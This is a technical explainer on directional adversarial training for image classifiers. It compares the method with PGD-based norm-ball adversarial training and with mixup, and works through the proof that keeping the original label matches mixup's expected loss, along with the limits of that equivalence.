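# Adversarial training that moves inputs toward examples of other classes

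## What are norm-bounded adversarial training and mixup?

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway. In the standard form, the alteration must be very small. A less common family of methods moves the input partway toward another training example, usually one of a different class. Its basic form, directional adversarial training, keeps the input's original label. These methods draw on two better-known techniques: norm-ball adversarial training, which keeps the label of a deliberately altered input, and mixup, which blends pairs of training examples.

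### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability for each class. Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so x is a list of 3,072 brightness values.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to lower a loss, which is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy. It compares the predicted probabilities p with a target y that also holds one number per class:

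L = −(y₁ log p₁ + y₂ log p₂ + … )

A one-hot label puts 1 on the true class and 0 on all the others, which reduces the cross-entropy loss to −log of the probability on the true class. For a cat picture, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. A soft label spreads the target over several classes, say 0.7 on cat and 0.3 on dog, and the general cross-entropy formula still works.

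An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to a natural one but that the model gets wrong. Attackers usually find such inputs with the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the input's 3,072 numbers would raise the loss. Each change may be too faint to see, but they all raise the loss.

### Training on the worst input in a norm ball

The standard formulation of the defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first specify what the attacker may do, and then train against the worst case within those limits:

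minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the change δ, of size at most ε, that maximizes the current model's loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep even this worst loss low. The label y stays the same throughout, which is reasonable only if no permitted change turns the picture into something else, so ε is kept small.

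The most common measure of size is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the list. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Digital images store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can change at once, independently of each other. The set of permitted inputs is called the norm ball around x, although under the ℓ∞ norm it is a box.

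Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so practice relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe with ten steps of 2/255:

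1. Start from a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every value by 2 levels, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back onto the ball: reset any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original to the nearest permitted one. Implementations also keep values between 0 and 255.
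5. Repeat from the second step until ten steps are done, then train on the result with the original label.

If the earlier value of 120 has a random start at 123 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, where it stays. Ten steps of 2 levels are enough to cross the whole permitted interval of 16, so a value can reach either end from any random start.

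PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, so an input with much higher loss could exist elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, so a network trained against PGD would resist other such attacks too. The experiment supports this for their networks but doesn't prove it, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients.

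According to Bartoldson and colleagues, an adversarial training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training iteration. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adversarial training is still among the most effective defences on standard benchmarks.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacks behind them

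Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a defended classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack, the norm and ε are also reported.

Higher robust accuracy tends to come with lower clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, includes for comparison an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. Adversarial training therefore raised robust accuracy by 44 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 8, though the two networks differ somewhat in size. This drop in clean accuracy is not unusual. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at this ε and found averages of 87.49%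 clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than what the same architecture, or a close relative, reaches with ordinary training.

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because any attack gives only an upper bound. If PGD fails to fool a model on some image, either the ball contains no adversarial example or PGD missed one. Gradient masking occurs when gradient attacks systematically miss adversarial examples that exist. For instance, a defence may make the loss flat or jagged around each input, so that the gradient vanishes or points in an unhelpful direction. PGD then stalls, and the model looks robust although a different attack can still break it. Designers can mask gradients by accident and may sincerely believe that their defence works.

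AutoAttack became the usual check because it makes this mistake harder to make. It is a fixed set of four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so a badly chosen step size cannot weaken them. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes and observes only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not hinder it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that FAB and Square did not succeed on any image that had withstood both PGD versions, and took this as consistent with an absence of gradient masking.

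The amount by which a PGD attack overstates robustness depends on the defence, so a reader cannot correct a PGD figure by subtracting a standard amount. For one fast training method at 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. For the training recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues follow, a 40-step PGD attack overstates robustness by only about 1 point. Some defences lose nearly all their measured robustness. RobustBench lists three published in 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy is 0.28% or less.

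AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a modification to an already robust network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack on RobustBench but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. An older defence falls from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators run parts of AutoAttack for longer or with more restarts. A good AutoAttack score is necessary but perhaps not sufficient to show that an unusual defence is robust.

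### The current yardstick

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 is the largest model from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher accuracy, 95.76% clean and 74.97% under AutoAttack, but the researchers measured these themselves and the leaderboard did not list their model. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of RobustBench's ordinarily trained network. However, they used a different architecture and 50 million generated images, so the comparison does not show that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy has gone away.

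Scale accounts for much of the progress since 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. A small network trained without such extra data does much worse. One leaderboard entry using ResNet-18, a common research model, reaches 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% robust accuracy. A robust accuracy of around 50% is therefore a fairer comparison for a new training method tested on a small network.

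The highest achievable accuracy on attacked images is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, such as a horse that no longer looked like one. Keeping the original label is therefore sometimes wrong, even when each pixel value changes by at most 8 levels.

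### Mixup

Mixup has a different purpose, which is mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train the network on blends of two examples, (x, y) and (x', y'), drawn at random from the training set:

mixed input = λx + (1 − λ)x'

mixed label = λy + (1 − λ)y'

The mixing coefficient λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first example. The input moves a fraction 1 − λ of the way toward the second, the partner example x'.

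Suppose x is a picture of a cat, x' is a picture of a dog, and λ = 0.7. Where the cat picture has brightness 200 and the dog picture has 40, the mixed picture has 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 40 = 152. The same arithmetic applies to all 3,072 values, and the result looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through. The label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. If the network assigns 60% to cat and 30% to dog, the cross-entropy is −0.7 log 0.6 − 0.3 log 0.3, or about 0.72. The loss is lowest when the network's output matches the mixed label exactly, so training pushes the predictions to change linearly as the input moves from one example to the other.

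For each blend, mixup draws a new λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose shape depends on α. With α = 1, every value is equally likely. With a small α such as 0.2, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so most blends stay close to one of the two originals. As α approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.

Mixup needs a few lines of code and almost no extra computation, since the usual implementation blends a batch with a shuffled copy of itself. With α = 1, Zhang and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 test error of one network from 5.6% to 4.2% and of a larger one from 3.8% to 2.7%. They also reported better resistance to adversarial examples. Blending only pairs from the same class did not bring the same gains in accuracy, which suggests that the benefit comes from blending examples of different classes.

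### A fixed distance or a fixed direction

Norm-ball training fixes a distance and lets the attacker search every direction. When an input is instead moved toward another example, its partner, the partner fixes the direction and only the distance varies. Each CIFAR-10 training image has 49,999 possible partners, so the data provide at most 49,999 directions. PGD picks its direction from the current model's gradients, so the direction changes as the model learns. Blending with a random partner takes little compute because it requires no input gradient, but the chosen direction is not guaranteed to be one in which the model is weak.

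The two methods also move inputs by very different distances. In the example above, the value of 200 fell to 152, a change of 48 levels, which is six times what the norm ball permits. To keep that value within 8 levels of the original, the input could move at most 5% of the way to its partner.

Norm-bounded adversarial training can justify keeping the original label because it moves the input only a small distance. That justification doesn't cover an image moved 30% of the way from a cat to a dog, so mixup changes the label by the same proportion, to 70% cat and 30% dog. Directional adversarial training moves the image in the same way but keeps the label "cat".

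## How does training on inputs moved toward other examples work?

*MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (Archambault, Mao and colleagues, 2019) introduced directional adversarial training (DAT) to explain why mixup works, but DAT can also be used on its own as a training method.

### Definition and algorithm

DAT requires two choices. One is a distribution Q over pairs of training examples. It is usually uniform, so every example is equally likely to be x and equally likely to be the partner x'. The other is the distribution P from which the algorithm draws λ, which Archambault and colleagues call the adversarial policy. The training problem is then:

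minimise over θ the average over (x, y), (x', y') from Q and λ from P of L(θ, λx + (1 − λ)x', y)

The partner's label y' does not appear in the loss.

For the cat and dog pictures from the mixup example, with λ = 0.7, the blended picture is the same, but the target is now 100% cat. If the network assigns 60% to cat, the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The loss keeps falling until the network assigns 100% to cat, whereas the mixup loss is lowest at 70%. On its own, this example would teach the network to be certain about an ambiguous picture. However, Q must be symmetric, so the pair (dog, cat) is as likely as (cat, dog). Dog pictures therefore move toward cats just as often and keep the label "dog". These examples push the network's prediction back toward dog, and with a suitable policy the average loss equals that of mixup.

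The loop below follows the implementation that Perrault Archambault describes in the thesis *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (2020), which expands on the 2019 paper:

```
for each epoch:
    A = a shuffled copy of the training set
    B = another shuffled copy, paired with A item by item
    for each batch of pairs (x, y), (x', y'):
        for each pair:
            draw λ from P
            z = λx + (1 − λ)x'
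        loss = average of L(θ, z, y) over the batch
        update θ with the gradient of the loss with respect to θ
```

Ordinary training also needs the gradient in the last line. The loop doesn't need the gradient with respect to the input, which PGD computes at every step. The moved input z doesn't depend on the network, so a program could prepare it in advance. It also doesn't need clipping, because each of its values lies between the corresponding values of two real pictures.

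CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each epoch uses 50,000 of the 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs. On average, one image per epoch is paired with itself and does not move. The main experiments in the thesis run for 200 epochs, so each image moves about 200 times, toward a different partner nearly every time.

Perrault Archambault's implementation draws a separate λ for each pair and takes partners from the whole training set. The original mixup code draws a single λ for a whole batch, so one batch may consist of nearly untouched pictures and the next of half-and-half blends, and it takes partners only from within the batch. The loss curves in the thesis are smoother with separate values of λ, but Perrault Archambault does not measure how much each change contributes.

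### Moves within a class and between classes

The algorithm does not look at labels when it picks a partner. With ten balanced classes, a tenth of the training set belongs to the same class as x, so about one move in ten is intra-class and nine in ten are inter-class. More generally, if class k makes up a share pₖ of the data, the share of inter-class moves is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

The inter-class share is 99% for a hundred balanced classes but only 50% for two. Class imbalance lowers it further. If 90% of examples belong to one class and 10% to another, the share is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 18%. Examples of the rare class then move toward the other class 90% of the time, and examples of the common class only 10% of the time.

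In another version of the paper, also titled *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2020) explain that they call the method directional adversarial training because it "preferentially" moves inputs toward other classes. But no step of the algorithm favors other classes. Inputs move mostly toward other classes only when most of the data belongs to those classes, as in CIFAR-10.

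An inter-class move can correct an overfitted class boundary, one that fits quirks of the training data too closely. Suppose the boundary between "cat" and "dog" passes very close to one cat picture. Moving that picture toward a dog may carry it across the boundary while it keeps the label "cat". If it does, the network misclassifies the moved picture, and the training update pushes the boundary away from the original. Dog pictures moved toward cats push the boundary the other way, which limits how far it can shift.

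Intra-class moves have a milder effect. Perrault Archambault compares them to ordinary training because a point between two examples of one class usually still lies in that class's region. A blend of two cats in different poses is not a realistic cat, but it probably doesn't resemble any other class more. Intra-class moves may also stop the inter-class moves from shifting the boundary too far. The thesis supports both ideas with two-dimensional sketches, not measurements on images.

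An obvious variant draws partners only from other classes. It needs the partner's label, but only to reject partners of the same class. In a thesis, Perrault Archambault proposes a similar restriction for mixup as future work, and predicts that using only inter-class pairs would improve robustness but reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Perrault Archambault also expects that using only intra-class pairs would perform about as well as ordinary training, which is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found when they blended only pairs of the same class. The thesis doesn't include a test of the prediction about inter-class pairs.

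On a ten-class dataset, the variant changes only a tenth of the moves, so its effect may well be small. With two balanced classes, it would double the number of moves between classes. When classes differ in size, the sampling order also matters. If the algorithm picks x first and then a partner from another class, (x, x') and (x', x) are no longer equally likely, so it no longer follows that the average loss matches mixup's. Redrawing both examples whenever they share a class keeps the two orders equally likely.

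### Comparison with norm-ball training

| | Norm-ball training with PGD | DAT |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Any, chosen from the current model's gradients | Toward one randomly drawn training example |
| Distance | At most ε for each value | A random fraction 1 − λ of the way to the partner |
| Choice of point | The highest loss that the search finds | Random, whatever the loss |
| Extra work per update | One gradient with respect to the input per attack step | One weighted average of two pictures |

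The two methods measure distance differently, so the distances are easy to misjudge. Suppose the colour values of two pictures differ by 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is about 64/255. With λ = 0.9, the input moves a tenth of the way toward the other picture, and its values change by about 6/255 on average. Under the policy that corresponds to mixup with α = 1, the input moves a third of the way on average, which changes its values by about 21/255.

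The usual limit of ε = 8/255 lies between these two averages, but even the shorter move almost certainly exceeds it, because ε limits the largest change to any single value, not the average change. Where one picture is black and the other white, the shorter move changes the value by about 25 levels and the longer one by 85. To keep that change within 8 levels, the input could move only about 3% of the way toward the other example, and the average change would then be 2 levels. PGD can change every value by the full 8 levels, so a DAT move that stays inside the norm ball uses only a small part of the change that the ball allows.

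Even when the changes are of similar size, they need not be equally hard for the model. For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th input value. FGSM gives each δᵢ the same sign as gᵢ, so every term is positive. In DAT, δᵢ is (1 − λ)(x'ᵢ − xᵢ), and its sign depends on which of the two pictures is brighter at that spot. Some terms raise the loss and others lower it.

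For a rough estimate of the difference this can make, assume that all the gradients have the same size g and that their signs are unrelated to the pictures. An FGSM step of 8/255 then raises the loss by 3,072 × 8/255 × g, or about 96g. A DAT move that changes every value by 6/255 typically changes the loss by only √3,072 × 6/255 × g, or about 1.3g, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. In real pictures, neighbouring values tend to vary together, and a dog picture contains features that a classifier associates with dogs, so an actual inter-class move could raise the loss by considerably more. But DAT cannot select the partners for which this happens.

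DAT also takes less compute per update than PGD training because it doesn't run a search. A ten-step PGD attack runs the network forward and backward ten times before the pass that updates the parameters. DAT needs only the final pass, so an update takes about as much compute as an ordinary one, but it may need more updates. Perrault Archambault trained one network with DAT and another with mixup for 1,000 epochs each, using policies with the same average loss, and found that the DAT loss fluctuated more and training converged more slowly. Perrault Archambault attributes this to noisier labels, since DAT gives either "cat" or "dog" as the target for a blend that mixup would always label 60% cat and 40% dog.

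### Is this adversarial training?

In the 2019 paper, Archambault and colleagues define adversarial training broadly, as training a model on examples that some designed strategy has altered, with their original labels. DAT fits this definition, and they conclude that its loss "indeed defines an adversarial training scheme". They also argue that the two methods reduce overfitting in the same way, by training the model to extend a label to unseen inputs around each example, which keeps class boundaries from running too close to the data.

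The objection is that DAT doesn't maximise anything. Norm-ball training minimises the average worst-case loss, whereas DAT minimises the average loss over random moves. If the model develops a weakness in some direction, PGD can find and exploit it in the next batch, but DAT keeps drawing partners and distances the same way.

The broad definition also covers too much, because it includes methods that usually count as data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies. Flipping a picture, cropping it or adding random noise, for example, deliberately alters the input and keeps the label. Perrault Archambault describes mixup without label mixing as a conventional augmentation scheme. The key distinction, according to the thesis, is that conventional adversarial training uses the point that maximises the loss, while DAT picks its point at random.

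The 2020 texts accordingly make a weaker claim, though not consistently. In their abstract, Archambault and colleagues describe mixup as belonging to a class "highly analogous to adversarial training", but they also call Untied MixUp, a generalisation in which the label weight need not equal λ, "a form of adversarial training". The thesis abstract replaces the second phrase with "a scheme possessing adversarial-training properties", but the thesis's conclusion still presents adversarial training as a working mechanism of mixup.

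The direction of these moves justifies the name "adversarial training" better than the broad definition does. Unlike adding random noise, moving an input toward an example of another class takes it toward a point where its original label is wrong. Suppose the model classifies both a cat and a dog correctly. Somewhere on the straight line between them, "cat" must stop being its top prediction. There, the model gives "cat" a probability of at most 50%, so if training keeps the label "cat", the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Every line between two correctly classified examples of different classes therefore contains inputs that are hard for the model.

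However, these inputs may be far from the cat picture. By the time the model changes its answer, the blend may look more like a dog, in which case the model is right and the original "cat" label is wrong. Norm-ball training looks for errors so close to the original that the label should still hold. Inter-class moves are directed at other classes, which justifies the term "directional", but this doesn't establish that they find the kind of error adversarial training is meant to remove.

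*MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2023) explains mixup without an adversary, showing that it implicitly regularises directional derivatives of all orders. A directional derivative measures how quickly a function changes as its input moves in a given direction, so on this account mixup restrains how the model's output varies as the input moves. This is compatible with the account based on DAT, since both concern the model's behaviour as an input moves.

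Perrault Archambault calls DAT "a conceptual novelty, rather than a performance improvement" and says its purpose is to give insight into mixup and Untied MixUp. The thesis recommends Untied MixUp for better accuracy, and its experiments measure errors on ordinary test images, not on attacked ones.

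## Why is keeping the label equivalent to mixing it?

Archambault and colleagues proved that DAT and mixup have the same expected loss for any network parameters if DAT draws λ from the right distribution. The proof requires that the loss be linear in its target and that each pair of examples be equally likely to come up in either order.

### Losses that are linear in the target

A loss is target-linear if the loss on a weighted sum of two targets is the same weighted sum of the two separate losses:

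L(θ, z, a·y + b·y') = a·L(θ, z, y) + b·L(θ, z, y')

Cross-entropy has this property because each entry of the target multiplies a logarithm that doesn't depend on the target. For the earlier blend with λ = 0.7, the network gives 60% cat and 30% dog, so the loss is 0.51 with the label "cat" and 1.20 with the label "dog". The weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.72, the same as the mixup loss on the mixed label.

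Perrault Archambault also tried a second target-linear loss, the negative cosine, which assigns each class a fixed vector and measures how closely the network's output points in that direction. However, the thesis reports that a bug made the code also divide by the length of the mixed target. This breaks linearity, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover those runs.

Squared error is not target-linear, but this turns out to be harmless. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, write it as ½‖y − u‖², where u is the network's output. Expanding the squares gives

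λ·½‖y − u‖² + (1 − λ)·½‖y' − u‖² = ½‖λy + (1 − λ)y' − u‖² + ½λ(1 − λ)‖y − y'‖²

The last term doesn't contain u, so it adds to the reported loss without changing any gradient. Absolute error is an exception to the equivalence, and DAT and mixup would train different models with it. For a mixed label of 70% cat and 30% dog, absolute error is lowest when the network outputs 70% cat. But if 70% of the labels are "cat" and 30% are "dog", the average absolute error is lowest when the network outputs 100% cat.

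### The proof

Let D(x → x', λ) be the DAT loss L(θ, λx + (1 − λ)x', y), where x moves toward x' with weight λ on x. Let p be the density from which mixup draws λ.

1. Split the mixup loss. By target-linearity, the loss on the blend z = λx + (1 − λ)x' is λ·L(θ, z, y) + (1 − λ)·L(θ, z, y'). The first part contains D(x → x', λ). The second also contains a DAT loss, because x' arrives at the same z when it moves toward x with weight 1 − λ on itself. The mixup loss is therefore

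   λ·D(x → x', λ) + (1 − λ)·D(x' → x, 1 − λ)

2. Average over λ, which multiplies both terms by p(λ) and integrates from 0 to 1.

3. Swap the names of x and x' in the second term. Since both orders are equally likely, this leaves the average over pairs unchanged, and the second term becomes (1 − λ)·p(λ)·D(x → x', 1 − λ).

4. Substitute λ for 1 − λ in the second integral. The term becomes λ·p(1 − λ)·D(x → x', λ).

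5. Add the two terms. Both now contain the same DAT loss, and the total is the integral of λ(p(λ) + p(1 − λ))·D(x → x', λ).

This is the expected loss of DAT with the adversarial policy

p'(λ) = λ(p(λ) + p(1 − λ))

It is a proper probability density, because its integral is the mean of λ plus the mean of 1 − λ, which is 1.

If mixup draws λ uniformly, then p(λ) = 1 everywhere and p'(λ) = 2λ. This is the Beta(2,1) distribution, which favours short moves because λ is nine times as likely to be near 0.9 as near 0.1. More generally, mixup with Beta(α, α) corresponds to DAT with Beta(α + 1, α). The average move covers α/(2α + 1) of the distance to the partner, which is a third for α = 1 and a seventh for α = 0.2.

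This Beta result is older than DAT. Ferenc Huszár's blog post *mixup: Data-Dependent Data Augmentation* (2017) derives it by treating the mixed label as a biased coin toss that selects y with probability λ and y' otherwise. If the loss is linear in the target, the toss leaves the expected loss unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of λ given that the coin selected y. Larger values of λ make selecting y more likely, so Beta(α, α) becomes Beta(α + 1, α). The post's code has these two parameters in the right order, but its formula reverses them. For α = 1, the reversed version would move each input two thirds of the way to its partner on average and still keep the label.

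In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) use the equivalence for an asymmetric mixing distribution, Beta(α, β). The matching policy, which keeps the label, draws the mixing weight from Beta(α + 1, β) with probability α/(α + β) and from Beta(β + 1, α) otherwise. This equivalence lets them analyse mixup as a change to the inputs alone.

### One point on the line

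Take one cat picture, one dog picture and the blend that is 80% cat and 20% dog. Under the policy 2λ, DAT can arrive at this blend from either end:

- The cat picture gets there with λ = 0.8, which has density 1.6, and brings the label "cat".
- The dog picture gets there with λ = 0.2, which has density 0.4, and brings the label "dog".

The two densities add up to 2, and "cat" accounts for 1.6 of that, or 80%. The average target is therefore 80% cat and 20% dog, which is the label mixup assigns. Mixup also produces this blend with a total density of 2, since each order of the pair contributes a density of 1.

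The average target therefore falls steadily from 100% cat at the cat picture to 50% at the midpoint and 0% at the dog picture, even though each training example keeps its label. At any point on the line, the network learns from all the examples that land nearby, and under a target-linear loss only their average target affects the expected loss.

The same count shows why deleting the label mixing from mixup code doesn't produce an equivalent form of DAT. The program would still draw λ from the symmetric Beta(α, α), so it would label each blend of a cat and a dog picture "cat" as often as "dog". The average target would be 50% cat and 50% dog along the whole line, even right beside the cat picture. A network could still learn something from this. With ten balanced classes, one partner in ten is another cat, so the target close to a cat picture, averaged over all partners, would be 55% cat and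 5% for each other class, compared with nearly 100% cat in mixup.

### Untied MixUp

Plain mixup always gives the first label the weight λ, so it matches only some DAT policies. To cover the rest, Archambault and colleagues introduced Untied MixUp, which gives the first label a weight γ(λ) that can be any function from [0, 1] to [0, 1]:

mixed label = γ(λ)y + (1 − γ(λ))y'

They proved that every DAT policy has the same expected loss as some Untied MixUp scheme, and that the converse also holds. To convert a DAT policy p' into Untied MixUp, use

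mixing density p(λ) = ½(p'(λ) + p'(1 − λ))

label weight γ(λ) = p'(λ) / (p'(λ) + p'(1 − λ))

The label weight is the same count as in the cat and dog example. The numerator measures how often x arrives at the blend, and the denominator measures how often either picture does. To convert Untied MixUp into DAT, use

p'(λ) = γ(λ)p(λ) + (1 − γ(1 − λ))p(1 − λ)

The proof follows the same five steps, with γ(λ) in place of λ as the weight on the first label. Setting γ(λ) = λ gives the policy for plain mixup.

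For a DAT policy Beta(α, β), the label weight has a simple closed form. The density p'(λ) is proportional to λ^(α−1)·(1 − λ)^(β−1), and p'(1 − λ) is proportional to (1 − λ)^(α−1)·λ^(β−1), with the same constant. Dividing both by λ^(β−1)·(1 − λ)^(β−1) leaves λ^(α−β) and (1 − λ)^(α−β), so

γ(λ) = λ^(α−β) / (λ^(α−β) + (1 − λ)^(α−β))

Only the difference α − β affects the label, though the individual values of α and β still determine how often each blend occurs. The table gives the average target, as a percentage of cat, at three points on the line between a cat and a dog.

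| DAT policy | α − β | Blend is 60% cat | Blend is 80% cat | Blend is 90% cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Beta(1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 55% | 67% | 75% |
| Beta(2, 1) | 1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Beta(3, 1) | 2 | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| Beta(5, 1) | 4 | 84% | 99.6% | 99.98% |

When α − β = 1, γ(λ) = λ, so Beta(β + 1, β) policies are the only Beta policies that correspond to plain mixup. With a larger difference, the target stays close to the nearer picture's label for longer, then changes quickly around the midpoint. With a difference between 0 and 1, the target is closer to 50/50 than the blend itself, even when the blend is mostly cat. If α is smaller than β, the target gives more weight to the farther picture's label.

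Perrault Archambault argues that a sensible γ should rise steadily from 0 to 1 and treat the two pictures symmetrically, and proves that it does both when α > 1 and β ≤ 1. The closed form shows that α > β is enough. Perrault Archambault's search for good policies in the thesis covered only the narrower range.

### When λ always exceeds one half

Suppose DAT draws λ uniformly between 0.5 and 1, so that no input moves past the midpoint. For any λ above 0.5, p'(1 − λ) is 0, so γ(λ) = 1. Each picture can produce only the blends on its own half of the line, so the average target is 100% cat up to the midpoint and 100% dog after it.

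This scheme uses the original label over half the line, whether or not that label is still right for a picture that is 55% cat. The loss is lowest for a model that switches abruptly at the midpoint. A network with continuous outputs can only approximate that switch by changing its prediction steeply there.

If λ always exceeded 0.7, DAT would never produce blends between 30% and 70% cat, so γ would be undefined for them and the scheme would set no target there. Archambault and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect the equivalence, because values of λ that never occur contribute nothing to the loss.

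Under the policy 2λ, one move in four goes past the midpoint, which puts the label "cat", for example, on a picture that is mostly dog. These moves make the target change gradually, even though their labels look wrong. Without them, the targets on either side of the midpoint would be hard labels.

Carratino and colleagues prove that mixup with λ drawn from Beta(α, α) has the same expected loss if λ comes only from the upper half of that distribution. The pair (cat, dog) with λ = 0.3 gives the same picture and mixed label as (dog, cat) with λ = 0.7, so only the second version is needed. Some implementations therefore replace λ with the larger of λ and 1 − λ. The equivalent DAT policy still covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. If p(λ) is 2 above one half and 0 below it, the formula gives p'(0.3) = 0.3 × (0 + 2) = 0.6, which is again 2λ. Simply turning off label mixing in such an implementation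 would not give an equivalent of mixup, because inputs would keep their hard labels but move at most halfway toward the other example.

### Limits of the equivalence

The theorem equates two expected losses. Since they are equal for every setting of the parameters, their gradients and their minima are equal too. Actual training, however, uses a finite number of random moves. For a fixed network and a fixed list of K pairs, Archambault and colleagues bound the probability that the average loss differs from its expectation by t or more:

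probability < 2·exp(−2t²K/δ²)

Here δ is the largest change in the loss that a different λ could cause for any pair. Suppose δ is 10 and t is 0.1. For the 50,000 moves of one CIFAR-10 epoch, the bound is about 0.00009. But the network changes after every batch, and for a batch of 128 the bound is greater than 1, so it does not limit the probability. Archambault and colleagues argue that with many moves the two methods have nearly the same loss landscape and so nearly the same solution, but they leave a rigorous proof to future work.

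DAT's gradients are also noisier. With cross-entropy and the usual softmax output, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score for "cat" is the predicted probability minus the target. If the network predicts 80% cat for the blend that is 80% cat, the mixup gradient is 0. The DAT gradient is −0.2 when the label is "cat", which happens 80% of the time, and +0.8 when it is "dog". These average to 0, but no single update is 0, and the standard deviation is 0.4. Mixup amounts to DAT with the random choice of label averaged out in advance. The extra noise is consistent with DAT's slower convergence in Perrault Archambault's comparison, where DAT also ended with a higher test error.

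The averaging also requires the same blend to receive both labels, which almost never happens. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, only about 20,000 pairs of pictures come up in both orders, if the pairs are independent. Under the policy 2λ, only about 270 of those produce two blends within one percentage point of each other. The network therefore has to average across similar blends of other cats and dogs, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

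Drawing new blends in every epoch helps prevent memorisation. If a program prepared 50,000 blends once and reused them throughout training, each would keep a single hard label, and a large network could memorise them all and bring the DAT loss close to zero. The mixup loss could not get that low, because the cross-entropy on a mixed label never falls below the label's entropy. For inter-class pairs and uniform λ, that minimum averages 0.5 nats.

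The proof also fails if the two orders of a pair are not equally likely. Unequal class sizes alone don't cause this. If 10% of examples belong to a rare class and the algorithm draws both pictures independently, rare pictures move toward common ones in 10% × 90% = 9% of draws, and common pictures move toward rare ones in 90% × 10% = 9%. The variant that picks x first and then a partner from another class does upset the balance. With these class sizes, any given common picture moves toward any given rare picture nine times as often as the reverse. Under the policy 2λ, the average target for a blend that is 80% rare is

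0.8 / (0.8 + 9 × 0.2) = 31% rare

The target reaches 50% only when the blend is 90% rare, so this choice of partners would push the class boundary close to the rare examples. Mixup with the same pairs would still label the blend 80% rare, because it takes the label from the blend's proportions rather than from how often each picture moves.

Unlabelled partners cause a similar problem. Huszár points out that the version with kept labels never uses the partner's label, so unlabelled pictures could serve as partners. But an unlabelled picture has no label to keep, so it cannot be moved. Every blend on the line from a labelled cat to an unlabelled dog would be labelled "cat". Labelled dogs would also move toward unlabelled cats, which may restore some of the balance, but keeping the label is no longer guaranteed to be equivalent to mixup on the same pictures.

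## How far and when are inputs moved, and what happens to clean accuracy?

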